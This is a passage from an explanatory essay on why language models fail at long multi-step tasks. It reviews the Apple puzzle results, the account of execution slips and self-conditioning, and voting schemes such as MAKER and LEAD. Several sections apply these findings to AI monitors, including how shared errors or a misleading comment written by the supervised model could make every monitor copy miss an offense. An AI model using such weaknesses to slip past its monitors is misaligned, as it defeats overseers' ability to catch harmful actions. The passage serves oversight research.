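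None of the objections clearly explains why Claude's accuracy fell between seven and eight disks, and none explains the failures on Checker Jumping puzzles that take 24 moves. Those puzzles were solvable and their answers were short enough to write out, so the models were at least partly at fault.

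## The case that models reason correctly but slip in long execution

Sinha and colleagues accept that the models failed the Apple puzzles, but they attribute the failure to execution. They define planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying out those steps. In their example, an agent that books flights might plan to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, apply any discounts, and then choose on cost and travel time. Even with a perfect plan, the agent could misread the baggage allowance on the ninth flight. Sinha and colleagues argue that the models in the Apple study had the right plan, because they followed it for many moves before going wrong.

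The study first appeared in September 2025, three months after the Apple paper. Sinha and colleagues later revised it and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in April 2026.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its step accuracy. It completes two steps without error with probability p × p, and t steps with probability p^t. The horizon length, H, is the number of steps at which this probability falls to a chosen success rate, s. Setting p^H equal to s and taking logarithms gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so:

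H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with a step accuracy of 99% has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one with 99.9% has the same chance of completing 693. That gain of less than one percentage point would barely show on a short test, but it makes the horizon ten times as long. The illusion in the study's title is that progress looks slow on short tests when it may be fast on long tasks.

The derivation assumes first that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and second that the model never corrects itself, so a single slip ruins the task. Sinha and colleagues offer the formula only as an intuition, and their experiments contradict the first assumption.

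Even so, the formula shows how a steady error rate can look like a cliff. These figures are an illustration, not measurements. They give the chance of solving Tower of Hanoi with a step accuracy of 99%:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

The solver's accuracy per move is the same with nine disks as with five, but each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. If each extra disk added only one move, the success rate would fall by at most one percentage point per disk. Raising the accuracy per move to 99.9% delays the drop by about three disks, with success rates of 77% for eight disks, 36% for ten and 2% for twelve.

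The assumptions hold better in some settings than in others. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that when some models add long numbers, their errors on a difficult kind of carry are independent and occur at a steady rate. Self-correction is also rare within a single written answer. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models arithmetic procedures to follow and found that the models hardly ever stated the right answer after stating a wrong one. Agents that can see the results of their actions do better. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 56.8% of later ones, so the formula would underestimate how often they succeed.

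### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues designed a task to test execution alone by giving models the plan and the knowledge they needed. The knowledge was a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. The plan came as one word per turn, and the model had to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and report the result. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both is 57. The main test used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models of several sizes and didn't let them write out intermediate steps.

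All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. With a steady accuracy of 99% per turn, half the runs would still have been free of mistakes after 69 turns. Reaching that point at 15 turns corresponds to an accuracy of only about 95%. This gap may be partly because the first turn is easier, since adding a number to zero takes no arithmetic. But accuracy on individual turns also kept falling after that. The scoring judged each turn against the model's own previous total, so wrong totals carried over from earlier turns don't explain the decline.

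Models stayed nearly perfect over long runs when they only looked up numbers or only added pairs of numbers. Their accuracy fell slowly when they had to add given numbers to a running total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The hard part seems to be keeping a value up to date while doing something else. A reviewer does much the same when working out which permissions an agent held at each point in a log.

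A steady error rate also makes the success rate fall as runs get longer, so a falling success rate doesn't by itself show that slips become more frequent. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) therefore measured the chance of an error at each step among runs that had not yet made one. It tested the small Qwen3-8B, without written working, on a ledger of 400 records. The model made no errors in 8,000 steps on a counter that only had to go up by one, but its errors in recognizing repeated records rose from 0.19% of steps in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Some repeats were harder to spot later on because the earlier record could be 300 steps back. False alarms also rose, from 1 of 3,860 new records to 39 of 3,740. A single step accuracy for the whole ledger would hide both the rise in errors and the difference between counting and recognizing repeats.

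### Self-conditioning

Accuracy might fall because the model's context gets longer, or because that context contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

Even with a completely correct history, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length does some harm. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further. Sinha and colleagues call this effect, in which past errors in the history make new ones more likely, self-conditioning. Increasing model size reduced the harm from length but not from errors. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, both very large models run without step-by-step reasoning, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Self-conditioning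 may occur because language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which may be another mistake when the text is full of them.

With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models no longer showed self-conditioning. They were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may train models to pursue the right answer instead of a plausible continuation. The software also deleted the reasoning from previous turns, so the models may have approached each turn afresh. Telling Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect, and telling models to recheck their previous total gave mixed results, partly because they made mistakes while rechecking. The evidence that reasoning removes self-conditioning therefore comes from one family of trained reasoning models. *Computation,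 Not Memory* (2026) supports it with a small test in which agents that reasoned issued fewer rule-breaking commands. Most of that reduction came from reasoning written at the current step and remained after the experimenters deleted all earlier reasoning.

One possible remedy for self-conditioning is to remove old mistakes from the model's context. Showing models only their most recent turns helped in the running-sum task. But a wrong total in that task exists only in the text, whereas an agent's mistake can also change a file or a database. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents partway through a task, after the agents had saved a wrong value, then edited the history and had another model take over.

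The second model got 66% of the remaining items right when given a truthful note about the agent's mistake, compared with 51% when given a note with no useful content. Rewriting the history to show that the agent had saved the correct value lowered the share from 50% to 44%, because the edit left the wrong value in place. A company that tidies an agent's log before handing the job to another model could cause the same problem.

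### How many steps a model can complete

In a further test, Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and measured the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Models that had to answer without writing out their working, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, managed about six at most. These figures date from 2025, and newer models have replaced all of those tested.

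If errors occurred at a steady rate, GPT-5 would have slipped about once every 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about once every 1,900. At Claude's rate, a task of 255 equally easy steps would succeed 88% of the time. Its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, almost never solved the 255-move Tower of Hanoi. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it is a reason not to carry a step count from one task to another. A sum is also unusually forgiving because the model can add the numbers in any order. Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, where order matters, and again found that models made no real progress without writing out their working.

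Tests published in 2026 use different tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable with these figures. The models Panda and colleagues tested answered 63% of five-step procedures correctly and 20% of 95-step ones. GPT 5.2 scored 9.8% on *LongCoT*, a benchmark whose individual steps leading models can do, though the problems also require planning. Newer models still do worse on tasks with more steps. On *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which tests code for simulated 3D worlds, GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-step tasks was about a fifth of its score on short ones. The score fell much less when the model worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool.

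Pai and Xian (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, compute an MD5 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier results. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to carry four large numbers from call to call. On the service where it worked best, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were correct (62%). A model that got each step right 99% of the time would be expected to get only 14% of runs right.

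But another 71 runs on that service produced no answer. Some were development runs that the researchers had aborted, though nearly half of the 71 stopped within the first 24 calls. Independent slips at a steady rate don't explain so many early stops, or why seven long runs skipped the same stretch, rounds 40 to 47 of 64. Panda and colleagues also found no readable answer in 43.1% of the failures on 95-step procedures. So a model can fail at execution by stopping or skipping ahead, as well as by getting a step wrong.

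### What slips explain poorly

Claude's drop between seven and eight disks is too steep for a steady slip rate, but a rising rate would explain more of it. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, propose that the chance of an error grows in proportion to the number of steps already taken. On their rearrangement puzzles, GPT-4o solved 78% of those needing 10 moves. At the same error rate per move, it would have solved 47% of those needing 30, but it solved 34%. The longer puzzles may also have been harder to plan, since the model had to find the moves itself.

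If Claude's slip rate started at zero and rose in this way, doubling the moves would raise its success rate to the fourth power instead of squaring it. The predicted success rate with eight disks would then be 6% to 41%, rather than 25% to 64%. At 6%, 25 attempts would all fail about one time in five.

The position of the first error is harder to reconcile with slips. Shojaee and colleagues report that models facing eight disks typically go wrong around move 40. But the first 127 moves of the eight-disk solution are the seven-disk solution with two pegs swapped. If half of all attempts fail by move 40, only about 11% would get through all 127 moves at a steady slip rate, and even fewer at a rising one. Claude solved more than half of the seven-disk puzzles. The move-40 figure covers several models, so the comparison is rough, but Claude seems to have done worse on the same moves when they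 belonged to a larger puzzle. A slip rate that depends only on how far the model has got can't explain that, but a decision not to work through such a long list could.

Chance can explain some of the other uneven errors. A solver that gets each move right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of getting past move 100 without a mistake and a 40% chance of making one by move 50. It could easily get past move 100 with 10 disks and make a mistake by move 50 with 12.

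River Crossing is a more serious problem for this view. A success rate below 11% on a puzzle of 11 crossings implies a step accuracy of at most 82%. Claude was nearly perfect on the 31-move Tower of Hanoi, and even a 95% success rate there implies a step accuracy of 99.8%. Its error rate per step must have been about a hundred times higher in River Crossing. Claude also tended to go wrong by the fourth crossing, before it had followed a correct plan for many steps. Deciding who should cross next is planning by Sinha and colleagues' definition, and the models seem to have been bad at it.

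Occasional slips don't explain the fall in token use either. A model that used the right method but sometimes made mistakes should write out more steps for a longer puzzle.

Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) tested the view more directly in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 play Tower of Hanoi one move at a time, using a tool that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. This should have helped if the models had failed only because they lost track of the disks, but they collapsed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote out the whole solution at once, and they often went in loops. Self-conditioning might explain the loops, because the models could see all their previous moves. The evidence is weak because each result comes from a single run, but it suggests that losing track of the disks was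 not the whole problem.

### When the whole task must be right

A client who needs a database moved without losing any records may not care whether an agent chose the wrong procedure or mistyped one command. Whether the errors come from reasoning or execution, a 99% chance of getting through 4,000 dependent steps without a mistake requires an error rate of about one in 400,000 steps.

The cause of an error affects how to fix it. Random slips tend to occur in different places on each attempt, so a second attempt or an independent check has a good chance of exposing them. But a model that chooses the wrong plan, or always skips the same rounds, is likely to repeat the mistake.

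The effect of errors also depends on whether the steps build on one another. If each stage of an agent's investigation relies on the last, every step must be right, and the formula p^t gives the chance of that. If a monitor judges 4,000 commands separately and one is bad, its chance of catching that command is its accuracy on that command, however many of the others it misjudges. Mistakes on the others cause false alarms, about 40 at an error rate of 1%.

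Judging steps separately has its own weakness, because a step can be correct in itself and still rely on an earlier mistake. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis sessions, attributes 52% of GPT-5.4's failures to problems with earlier information or results. Across the models it tested, the most common failure of this kind was a turn that was sound in itself but used a wrong earlier result. Serval produced the same pattern deliberately by adding 10 to the counter in the model's history. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and every later step followed correctly from the one before, so a monitor that compared only neighboring steps would have approved all of those later steps. When Serval supplied the true count before each new record, the model returned to the right number within two steps in every run.

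## Does the drop persist in repaired tests and newer models?

The simplest way to test several objections to the Apple study is to fix the fault and rerun the puzzle. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues at the Spanish National Research Council did this for Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing. They kept the Apple prompts almost unchanged and gave one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten attempts at each puzzle.

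### The original puzzles, repaired

The team tested Tower of Hanoi with three to ten disks and split each solution across successive requests. Each request showed the model the current position and asked for a fixed number of further moves. This kept each answer short, so the token budget should not have mattered. Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks, which is where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had collapsed when it wrote out all the moves at once.

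This is strong evidence against the output limit as an explanation. It is weaker evidence against slips in execution, because one wrong move in any batch still ruined the attempt. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, and a model that slipped once in every 190 moves would succeed about that often with eight disks. Gemini may also have given up on long procedures, as Chan found Claude did. Its token use per request rose with the number of disks until it began to fail, and then dropped. The size of the full puzzle may have made it stop working early, even though each request asked for only part of the solution.

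The team also had two copies of the model take turns, each continuing from the other's latest moves. This setup did worse and began to struggle at four disks, a 15-move puzzle. The models mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal, as Claude did when Su and colleagues had it play one move at a time. These moves don't look like slips in carrying out a good plan. But Gemini did better on the same puzzles alone, so the turn-taking must have caused some of the trouble.

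The River Crossing results were very different. Once the team left out the unsolvable puzzles, Gemini reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It did worst, and used the most tokens, on puzzles with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

This is because of the number of seats in the boat. With four seats, two pairs can cross, one pair can row back, and the same two trips repeat until everyone is across. Each actor always stays with their agent, so no crossing can break the rule, and 100 pairs take 197 crossings. With three seats, moving only whole pairs makes no progress, so the solver has to split them up and plan several crossings ahead. Five pairs can cross in 11 trips, but very few sequences work.

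Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also attribute the difficulty to the small number of solutions. Their claim that the puzzle gets easier again with more than five pairs and the same boat can't be right, because those puzzles are impossible. Still, a model that makes 197 correct crossings in one puzzle but fails on another that needs only 11 isn't failing because the solution is too long. The result supports Lawsen's objection to measuring difficulty by the number of moves, and suggests that planning was the weak point in the small puzzles.

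In the Apple tests, adding a disk makes both the puzzle larger and the solution longer. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) separates the two by keeping the number of disks at ten and varying how many of the opening moves the model must list. The disks had shuffled labels, so a memorized solution was useless. Accuracy fell with longer lists much as it had in the Apple tests, and the fall fitted a formula in which small random errors accumulate. Length alone can therefore produce the drop in Tower of Hanoi. Other factors may also have contributed in the Apple tests, and the shuffled labels make every move harder because the model has to keep working out which disk is smaller.

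### Searching graphs and planning proofs

Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, looked for the same drop outside the puzzles. In their main task, the prompt lists one-way links between numbered points, such as (5, 3) and (3, 6), and the model must give a path from one point to another, such as 5 to 3 to 6. A path always exists. The difficulty depends on the lookahead, the number of steps a solver has to explore before it can tell which first step is right. If two links lead away from the start and both routes continue for 100 steps, the lookahead is about 100.

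On the hard part of an older test called NLGraph, the reasoning models o3-mini (from OpenAI) and DeepSeek R1 scored 99% and 96%, but the average lookahead was below two. On new graphs with lookaheads from 2 to 800, every model's accuracy fell abruptly to zero. The reasoning models lasted longer than the ordinary ones, dropping at lookaheads of about 100 to 200, or sooner when more branches led away from the start. The team could afford to run the larger o3 only on a small sample. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, it scored 10% with two branches and zero with more.

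The team checked the stop reason on each response to see whether token limits caused the drop. R1 and o3-mini rarely reached the limit, and they produced less text at the largest lookaheads.

A simpler version of the task used chains, in which each point links only to the next, so the solver doesn't have to search for a path. Models did better on chains than on branching graphs, but their accuracy still dropped on long ones. When the team listed the links in the order of travel instead of shuffling them, every model was nearly perfect. Shuffling makes the model find each link in the list but doesn't change the length of the answer, so neither the output limit nor the number of steps can explain the failures.

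Rameshkumar and colleagues conclude that the models fail at reasoning. The results on chains fit a failure of execution better, since the solver has nothing to decide, but they don't fit a steady error rate. A longer chain also gives the solver a longer list to search, which makes each step harder.

The team then read 20 of R1's transcripts on large branching graphs where it had wrongly reported that no path existed. In 15 of them, R1 overlooked a link it needed partway along the path, and in five it missed one of the links leading away from the start. Its later steps were consistent with the mistake and led to the false conclusion.

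The proof task presented the same graphs as statements about a person with made-up attributes, and models had to give only the next step of a proof. R1 and o3 began to fail at lookaheads between 10 and 64. On the easier versions, their scores settled near chance, which is 50% with two possible steps and 25% with four. GPT-4o, which usually answered in fewer than ten tokens, got the highest scores on the hard cases, probably because it guessed more often.

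The team also took real mathematical proofs, altered one line in each, and asked models to find the mistake. Accuracy again dropped sharply on longer proofs. The models sometimes reported errors in unaltered proofs, though the proofs were noisy enough to account for some of these reports.

Rameshkumar and colleagues measured the lookahead between points in large real networks to estimate how often such hard cases arise. In a big knowledge graph and in a pool of 24 other datasets, the 99th percentile was a lookahead of 100, so only about 1% of cases exceeded the level where the models began to fail. Hard cases seemed more common among proofs. Next-step accuracy dropped at lookaheads of about 16 to 32, and half of the proofs in the collection were longer than 16 lines and a quarter were longer than 32.

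Neither figure gives a failure rate directly. The network figure counts every pair of points equally, but people choose which pairs to ask about. The proof figure counts each line of text as a step of lookahead, but someone reading a finished proof doesn't have to search for the next line.

### Newer models on the Apple puzzles

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other models on nine tasks, including all the Apple puzzles except Blocks World. All six models solved the two easiest levels of Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. In Checker Jumping, several models failed from the second level, while GPT-5 Pro succeeded at higher levels than the others. Only GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro stayed accurate throughout River Crossing.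 Across all nine tasks, GPT-5 Pro's accuracy was about 80% and Gemini 3 Pro's was more than 70%.

The program that checked Checker Jumping answers accepted jumps over checkers of the same color, which the rules forbid. This made it slightly too lenient, so overly strict grading doesn't explain the failures. The River Crossing successes are harder to interpret because the prompt used the familiar jealous-husbands version, which seemed to help the models Chan tested. Utsho and colleagues report difficulty levels rather than the number of disks or checkers, so their results don't show how far the newer models got beyond Apple's collapse points.

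*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro succeeds on the standard version of Blocks World and that its token use rises in proportion to the complexity of the plan, whereas Apple saw token use drop. The steady rise and summaries of the model's reasoning both suggest that Gemini works through the stacks one block at a time. The rise could also mean that the puzzles never reached the model's limit.

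These studies don't test Bubeck's claim that the problem is gone from GPT-5.5 onward, and they include no Claude model newer than 3.7 Sonnet. Their results therefore don't show how GPT-6 Astra or any recent Claude model would do on the puzzles.

### Following citations through a long text

In *GraphNIAH*, Tran and Saparov (2026) tested more recent models on a related task. Each prompt contains up to about 200,000 tokens of reference lists from scientific papers, mixed with other material such as code or essays. The model must determine whether one paper connects to another through a series of citations. The papers all appeared in April 2026 or later, after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't rely on memory. A question's depth is the number of papers on the path, including both ends.

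GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in July 2026, scored 75% at a depth of 8 and 54% at a depth of 32. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model seems to have kept much of its ability. But these totals combine three kinds of question with very different guessing rates:

| Question | Guessing | Depth 8 | Depth 16 | Depth 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are these two papers connected? | 50% | 96% | 58% | 53% |
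| Which of these four papers is connected? | 25% | 100% | 86% | 69% |
| How many papers are connected? | 0.7% | 29% | 26% | 42% |
| All questions | 25% | 75% | 56% | 54% |

On the yes/no questions, Sol ended up no better than chance. It recognized 13 of 14 real connections at depth 8, 3 of 20 at depth 16, and 1 of 21 at depth 32. It got every unconnected pair right, but only because it answered "no" to almost everything.

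The counting task requires the model to visit every connected paper, however long the path between any two of them, so scores fall with the size of the network rather than with depth. Sol gave the exact count for only 2 of 40 networks of 250 papers, which is close to collapse in Apple's sense. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, released in September 2026, fell from 79% on networks of 100 papers to 25% on networks of 250.

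Tran and Saparov ran these tests at the lowest reasoning setting, so Sol might do better at a higher one. They tried higher settings on three other models. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper relative of Sol, improved from 38% to 48% while producing eight times as much text. Gemini 3.8 Flash and a small Qwen model didn't reliably improve.

### Sudden and gradual falls

Sol's results show that the shape of the drop can depend heavily on the question. Adjusted for lucky guesses, its multiple-choice scores look roughly consistent with a constant error rate per unit of depth. The score at depth 16 implies about 93% at depth 8 and 74% at depth 32, and Sol actually scored 100% and 69%. With only 26 to 38 questions at each depth, these differences could be chance.

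The same calculation is far off for the yes/no questions. If Sol recognizes 93% of real connections at a depth of 8, a constant error rate per step would lower that to about 85% at a depth of 16, but it recognized 15%. Both kinds of question require finding a path of the same length, but the multiple-choice questions always have a correct option, so the model can't answer that there is no connection.

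Tran and Saparov tested this explanation on three other models by adding "none of these", which was never the right answer, to the multiple-choice questions. Luna's score fell from 68% to 14% and the small Qwen model's from 72% to 15%, both below the 20% expected from guessing. Those two models also produced about half as much text, which suggests they stopped searching sooner. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 97%. Tran and Saparov didn't run this test on Sol, but its near-constant "no" on deep questions fits the same pattern.

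Other sudden drops may partly reflect how researchers measure them. Utsho and colleagues found the steepest fall between their third and fourth difficulty levels, but difficulty does not rise by a fixed amount from one level to the next. In the GraphNIAH table, depth doubles with each column, so even a steady slip rate would make the drop in scores look steep, though not steep enough to explain Sol's yes/no scores.

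### A limit that moves

Newer models usually get further before they fail. Gemini 3.8 Flash came out six weeks after Gemini 3.6 Flash, and on multiple-choice citation questions at a depth of 16 it scored 100%, compared with 62% for the older model. At a depth of 32 the scores were 81% and 46%. The newer model still did poorly on yes/no questions at that depth, where it tended to answer "yes" and rejected only 8 of 22 unconnected pairs.

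A limit that moves this far in six weeks is hard to describe as a fundamental barrier to reasoning. The Apple team could answer that newer models have trained on more examples like these, as Kambhampati suspects happened with the puzzles. The papers in GraphNIAH were new to the models, but following links between items is a familiar exercise, so the results don't rule out that explanation. The team was right that the drop isn't caused by its test design, since it also appears with short answers, on solvable problems and on unrelated tasks.

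Lawsen's original comment combined two arguments, that models run out of tokens and that they stop early. Running out of tokens doesn't explain the failures in the step-by-step Tower of Hanoi or on the graphs. The argument that models stop early is now stronger, because a model that answers "no" before it finishes searching would produce the most abrupt fall in these results.

Sinha and colleagues' account of slips fits the ten-disk lists and Sol's multiple-choice scores. It works less well for small River Crossing puzzles, where the difficulty is choosing the next crossing, and it explains the shuffled chains only if the error rate rises. It also doesn't explain why adding the option to report that nothing was there should lower a score by more than 50 percentage points. A company can't fix this drop in a monitor by removing the option, because most of the work a monitor reviews may have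 nothing wrong with it.

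## Do small steps, voting and outside checkers remove the limit?

In most of the tests so far, one model had to produce a whole answer by itself. A company setting up a monitor could instead split the work into many short requests, ask for several answers to each and compare them, or give the model software that checks its work. If such an arrangement removes the drop, the limit comes from making a model work alone in one pass, and a company could raise it without a better model.

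### A million moves without an error

MAKER, a system from the AI laboratory of the technology company Cognizant, solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks in November 2025. That takes 1,048,575 moves, and it made no mistakes. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, describe how they combined gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that answers without a long reasoning phase, with an ordinary program that runs this loop:

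1. The program sends the model the rules, a strategy that works for any even number of disks, the current position and the previous move. It asks for the next move and the position that results.
2. It discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again.
3. It counts each remaining reply as a vote and keeps asking until one answer leads every other by three votes.
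4. It passes the winning position to a fresh request for the next move.

The program discards long replies because those over about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Bad formatting was also a warning sign. When the team repaired badly formatted replies instead of discarding them, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would explain.

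The mathematics of the voting rule is simple if the right answer competes with a single wrong one. Let p be the step accuracy, here the chance that one reply is right, and k the lead an answer needs. For every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, there is a mirror image, with every vote switched, in which the wrong answer wins. The winner has k more votes than the loser in both, so the first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. The chance that the right answer wins is therefore:

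1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With a step accuracy of 99%, the odds in favor of the right answer are 99 to 1 on a single vote. A lead of three raises them to 99^3, or about 970,000 to 1. A million-step run would then contain about one mistake on average, and would have a 34% chance of containing none. A lead of four raises the odds to about 96 million to 1 and the chance of a flawless run to 99%. The same calculation gives these chances for other step accuracies:

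| Lead required | Step accuracy 90% | Step accuracy 99% | Step accuracy 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 votes | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| 3 votes | 0% | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | 0% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 6 votes | 14% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 8 votes | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A lead of three votes was enough for Meyerson and colleagues because their model made only about one error in 1,000 replies. Longer tasks cost little extra per step. If the model gets 99% of steps right, raising the required lead by one vote allows a task 99 times as long. But each vote has to be on a single move. If each request covered 1,000 moves, two replies would agree only if all 1,000 moves matched, and by the team's formula the run would cost more than 10,000 times as much.

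The Apple team had also put the Tower of Hanoi method in its prompt, and reasoning models still collapsed at about eight disks. In MAKER, a weaker kind of model solved 20 disks because no request contained the long task. The model was never asked for a million moves at once, so it could not reject the task as too long, and it never saw a history of its own mistakes. Its error rate per move also stayed about the same as disks were added, whereas Claude seems to have done worse on the same moves when they were part of a larger puzzle.

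For Tower of Hanoi, then, the collapse seems to come from working in one pass, but splitting the task isn't enough by itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed from about eight disks when it gave its moves in batches, and two copies taking turns, with no vote to settle each move, did worse. MAKER also leaves the model nothing to plan, because Meyerson and colleagues wanted to study execution separately from insight, their term for ideas about how to solve a problem. Their result supports Sinha and colleagues' account of this puzzle, but it doesn't address the Apple team's findings on puzzles that require search.

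### What voting needs from an oversight task

MAKER needs someone to define the steps in advance. Kar and Kumar (2025), in *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving for Robust Long Horizon Tasks*, call this unrealistic for real work, where the boundaries between steps are irregular and a system has to infer them. They also object to how much repeated sampling it requires. Their alternative still depends on predefined steps, because it assigns each Tower of Hanoi move a place on a grid beforehand. Meyerson and colleagues had models propose and vote on ways to split a problem. Early results on multiplying large numbers were promising, but the team describes finding good splits as an open question.

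Some oversight work is already divided into small steps, such as checking whether each of 4,000 commands stayed inside a permitted folder. An investigation can't be divided in advance, because an agent can't know which record to open third until it has read the second.

Voting also works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step, not just on average. A monitor that can only approve or flag must therefore be right more than half the time on each item, including the bad ones. If it is right less than half the time on an item, extra votes make the right answer less likely to win. For example, if a monitor has a 40% chance of flagging a particular bad command, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten lowers it to 2%.

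GPT-5.6 Sol recognized only 1 of 21 real connections on the deepest yes/no citation questions. If it had that same 1-in-21 chance of recognizing each connection, a vote that required a lead of three would find about one connection in 8,000. A company could instead flag any item that at least one of 20 readings flags. That might help a monitor that rarely raises an alarm, but it would also produce more false alarms. With a false alarm rate of 1% per reading, 20 independent readings would flag 18% of sound items.

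Finally, the replies must not share errors. This held fairly well in Tower of Hanoi. In two test runs on the same 10,000 moves, gpt-4.1-mini never got the same move wrong in both. Even so, one move in the full run took 18 rounds of voting, and Meyerson and colleagues found no apparent reason why a few moves were so much harder. Shared errors seem more likely in oversight, because the supervised model writes much of what the monitor reads. A misleading comment in a program could push every copy of the monitor toward the same wrong verdict.

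Even if every vote on a single step were correct, a monitor could miss an offense like the disguised credential in OpenAI's long session, because splitting the log would separate the pieces of evidence it needs to connect.

### Steps that a model keeps getting wrong

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested isolated steps on Checker Jumping as well as Tower of Hanoi. The researchers gave the models a winning strategy, allowed no tools, and requested each move separately, showing only the current board. This generally beat letting a model continue as long as it could before restarting, so isolating steps seems to help more than just keeping the text short does.

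In Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, had an error rate of at most 8% on any move. In Checker Jumping, it was almost always right on most moves, but with 12 or more checkers a side it got a few wrong more than half the time. When it made these errors, it usually chose the correct move but then miscopied the board, leaving out one checker from a long row of the same color, whereas GPT-5.2 tended to add one.

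A single move like this is enough to ruin the attempt. The vote settles on the wrong board, the program passes that board to the next request, and no later request has the information to correct it. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck. Their remedy, LEAD, gives the model a little more context when a move looks doubtful:

1. The program asks for the next move several times, usually as many times as there are checkers on each side. If every reply agrees, it accepts the answer.
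2. If they disagree, it asks for the next eight moves, starting once from the current board and once from the board before it.
3. It discards any sequence that contradicts the moves it has already accepted.
4. It takes each remaining sequence's answer for the doubtful move as a vote, and continues until one answer leads by three.

This helps because a model may fail at a move when it starts there but get it right when it arrives from an earlier one. On the hardest move for GPT-5.2 with 15 checkers a side, the model was right 50% of the time when it started at that move, 74% when it started one move earlier and 100% when it started two moves earlier. These are the success rates on whole puzzles:

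| Model | Checkers a side | Isolated steps | Isolated steps with voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting on isolated steps, GPT-5.2 mostly failed with 13 checkers a side, always succeeded with 14, always failed with 15 and nearly always succeeded with 16. There is no single size beyond which it fails, because success depends on whether the puzzle contains a move that the model consistently gets wrong. Testing the system at 14 and 16 would have given no warning of the failures at 15.

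LEAD uses many more tokens than plain voting. With 13 checkers a side, o4-mini used about 7 million on a 195-move solution, compared with 1.5 million. LEAD also starts its closer look only when the first replies disagree, so it misses any mistake that they all share. With 17 checkers a side, GPT-5.2's first replies agreed on wrong answers so often that Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of first replies from 17 to 70 to get the result in the table.

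They also found that different models struggle with largely different moves, so they suggest combining models. This could help in oversight too, since a second model may catch what every copy of the first one misses. But LEAD's particular remedy relies on comparing eight-move sequences that a known strategy determines, and most judgments about an agent's conduct involve no such sequence.

### The dispute over tools

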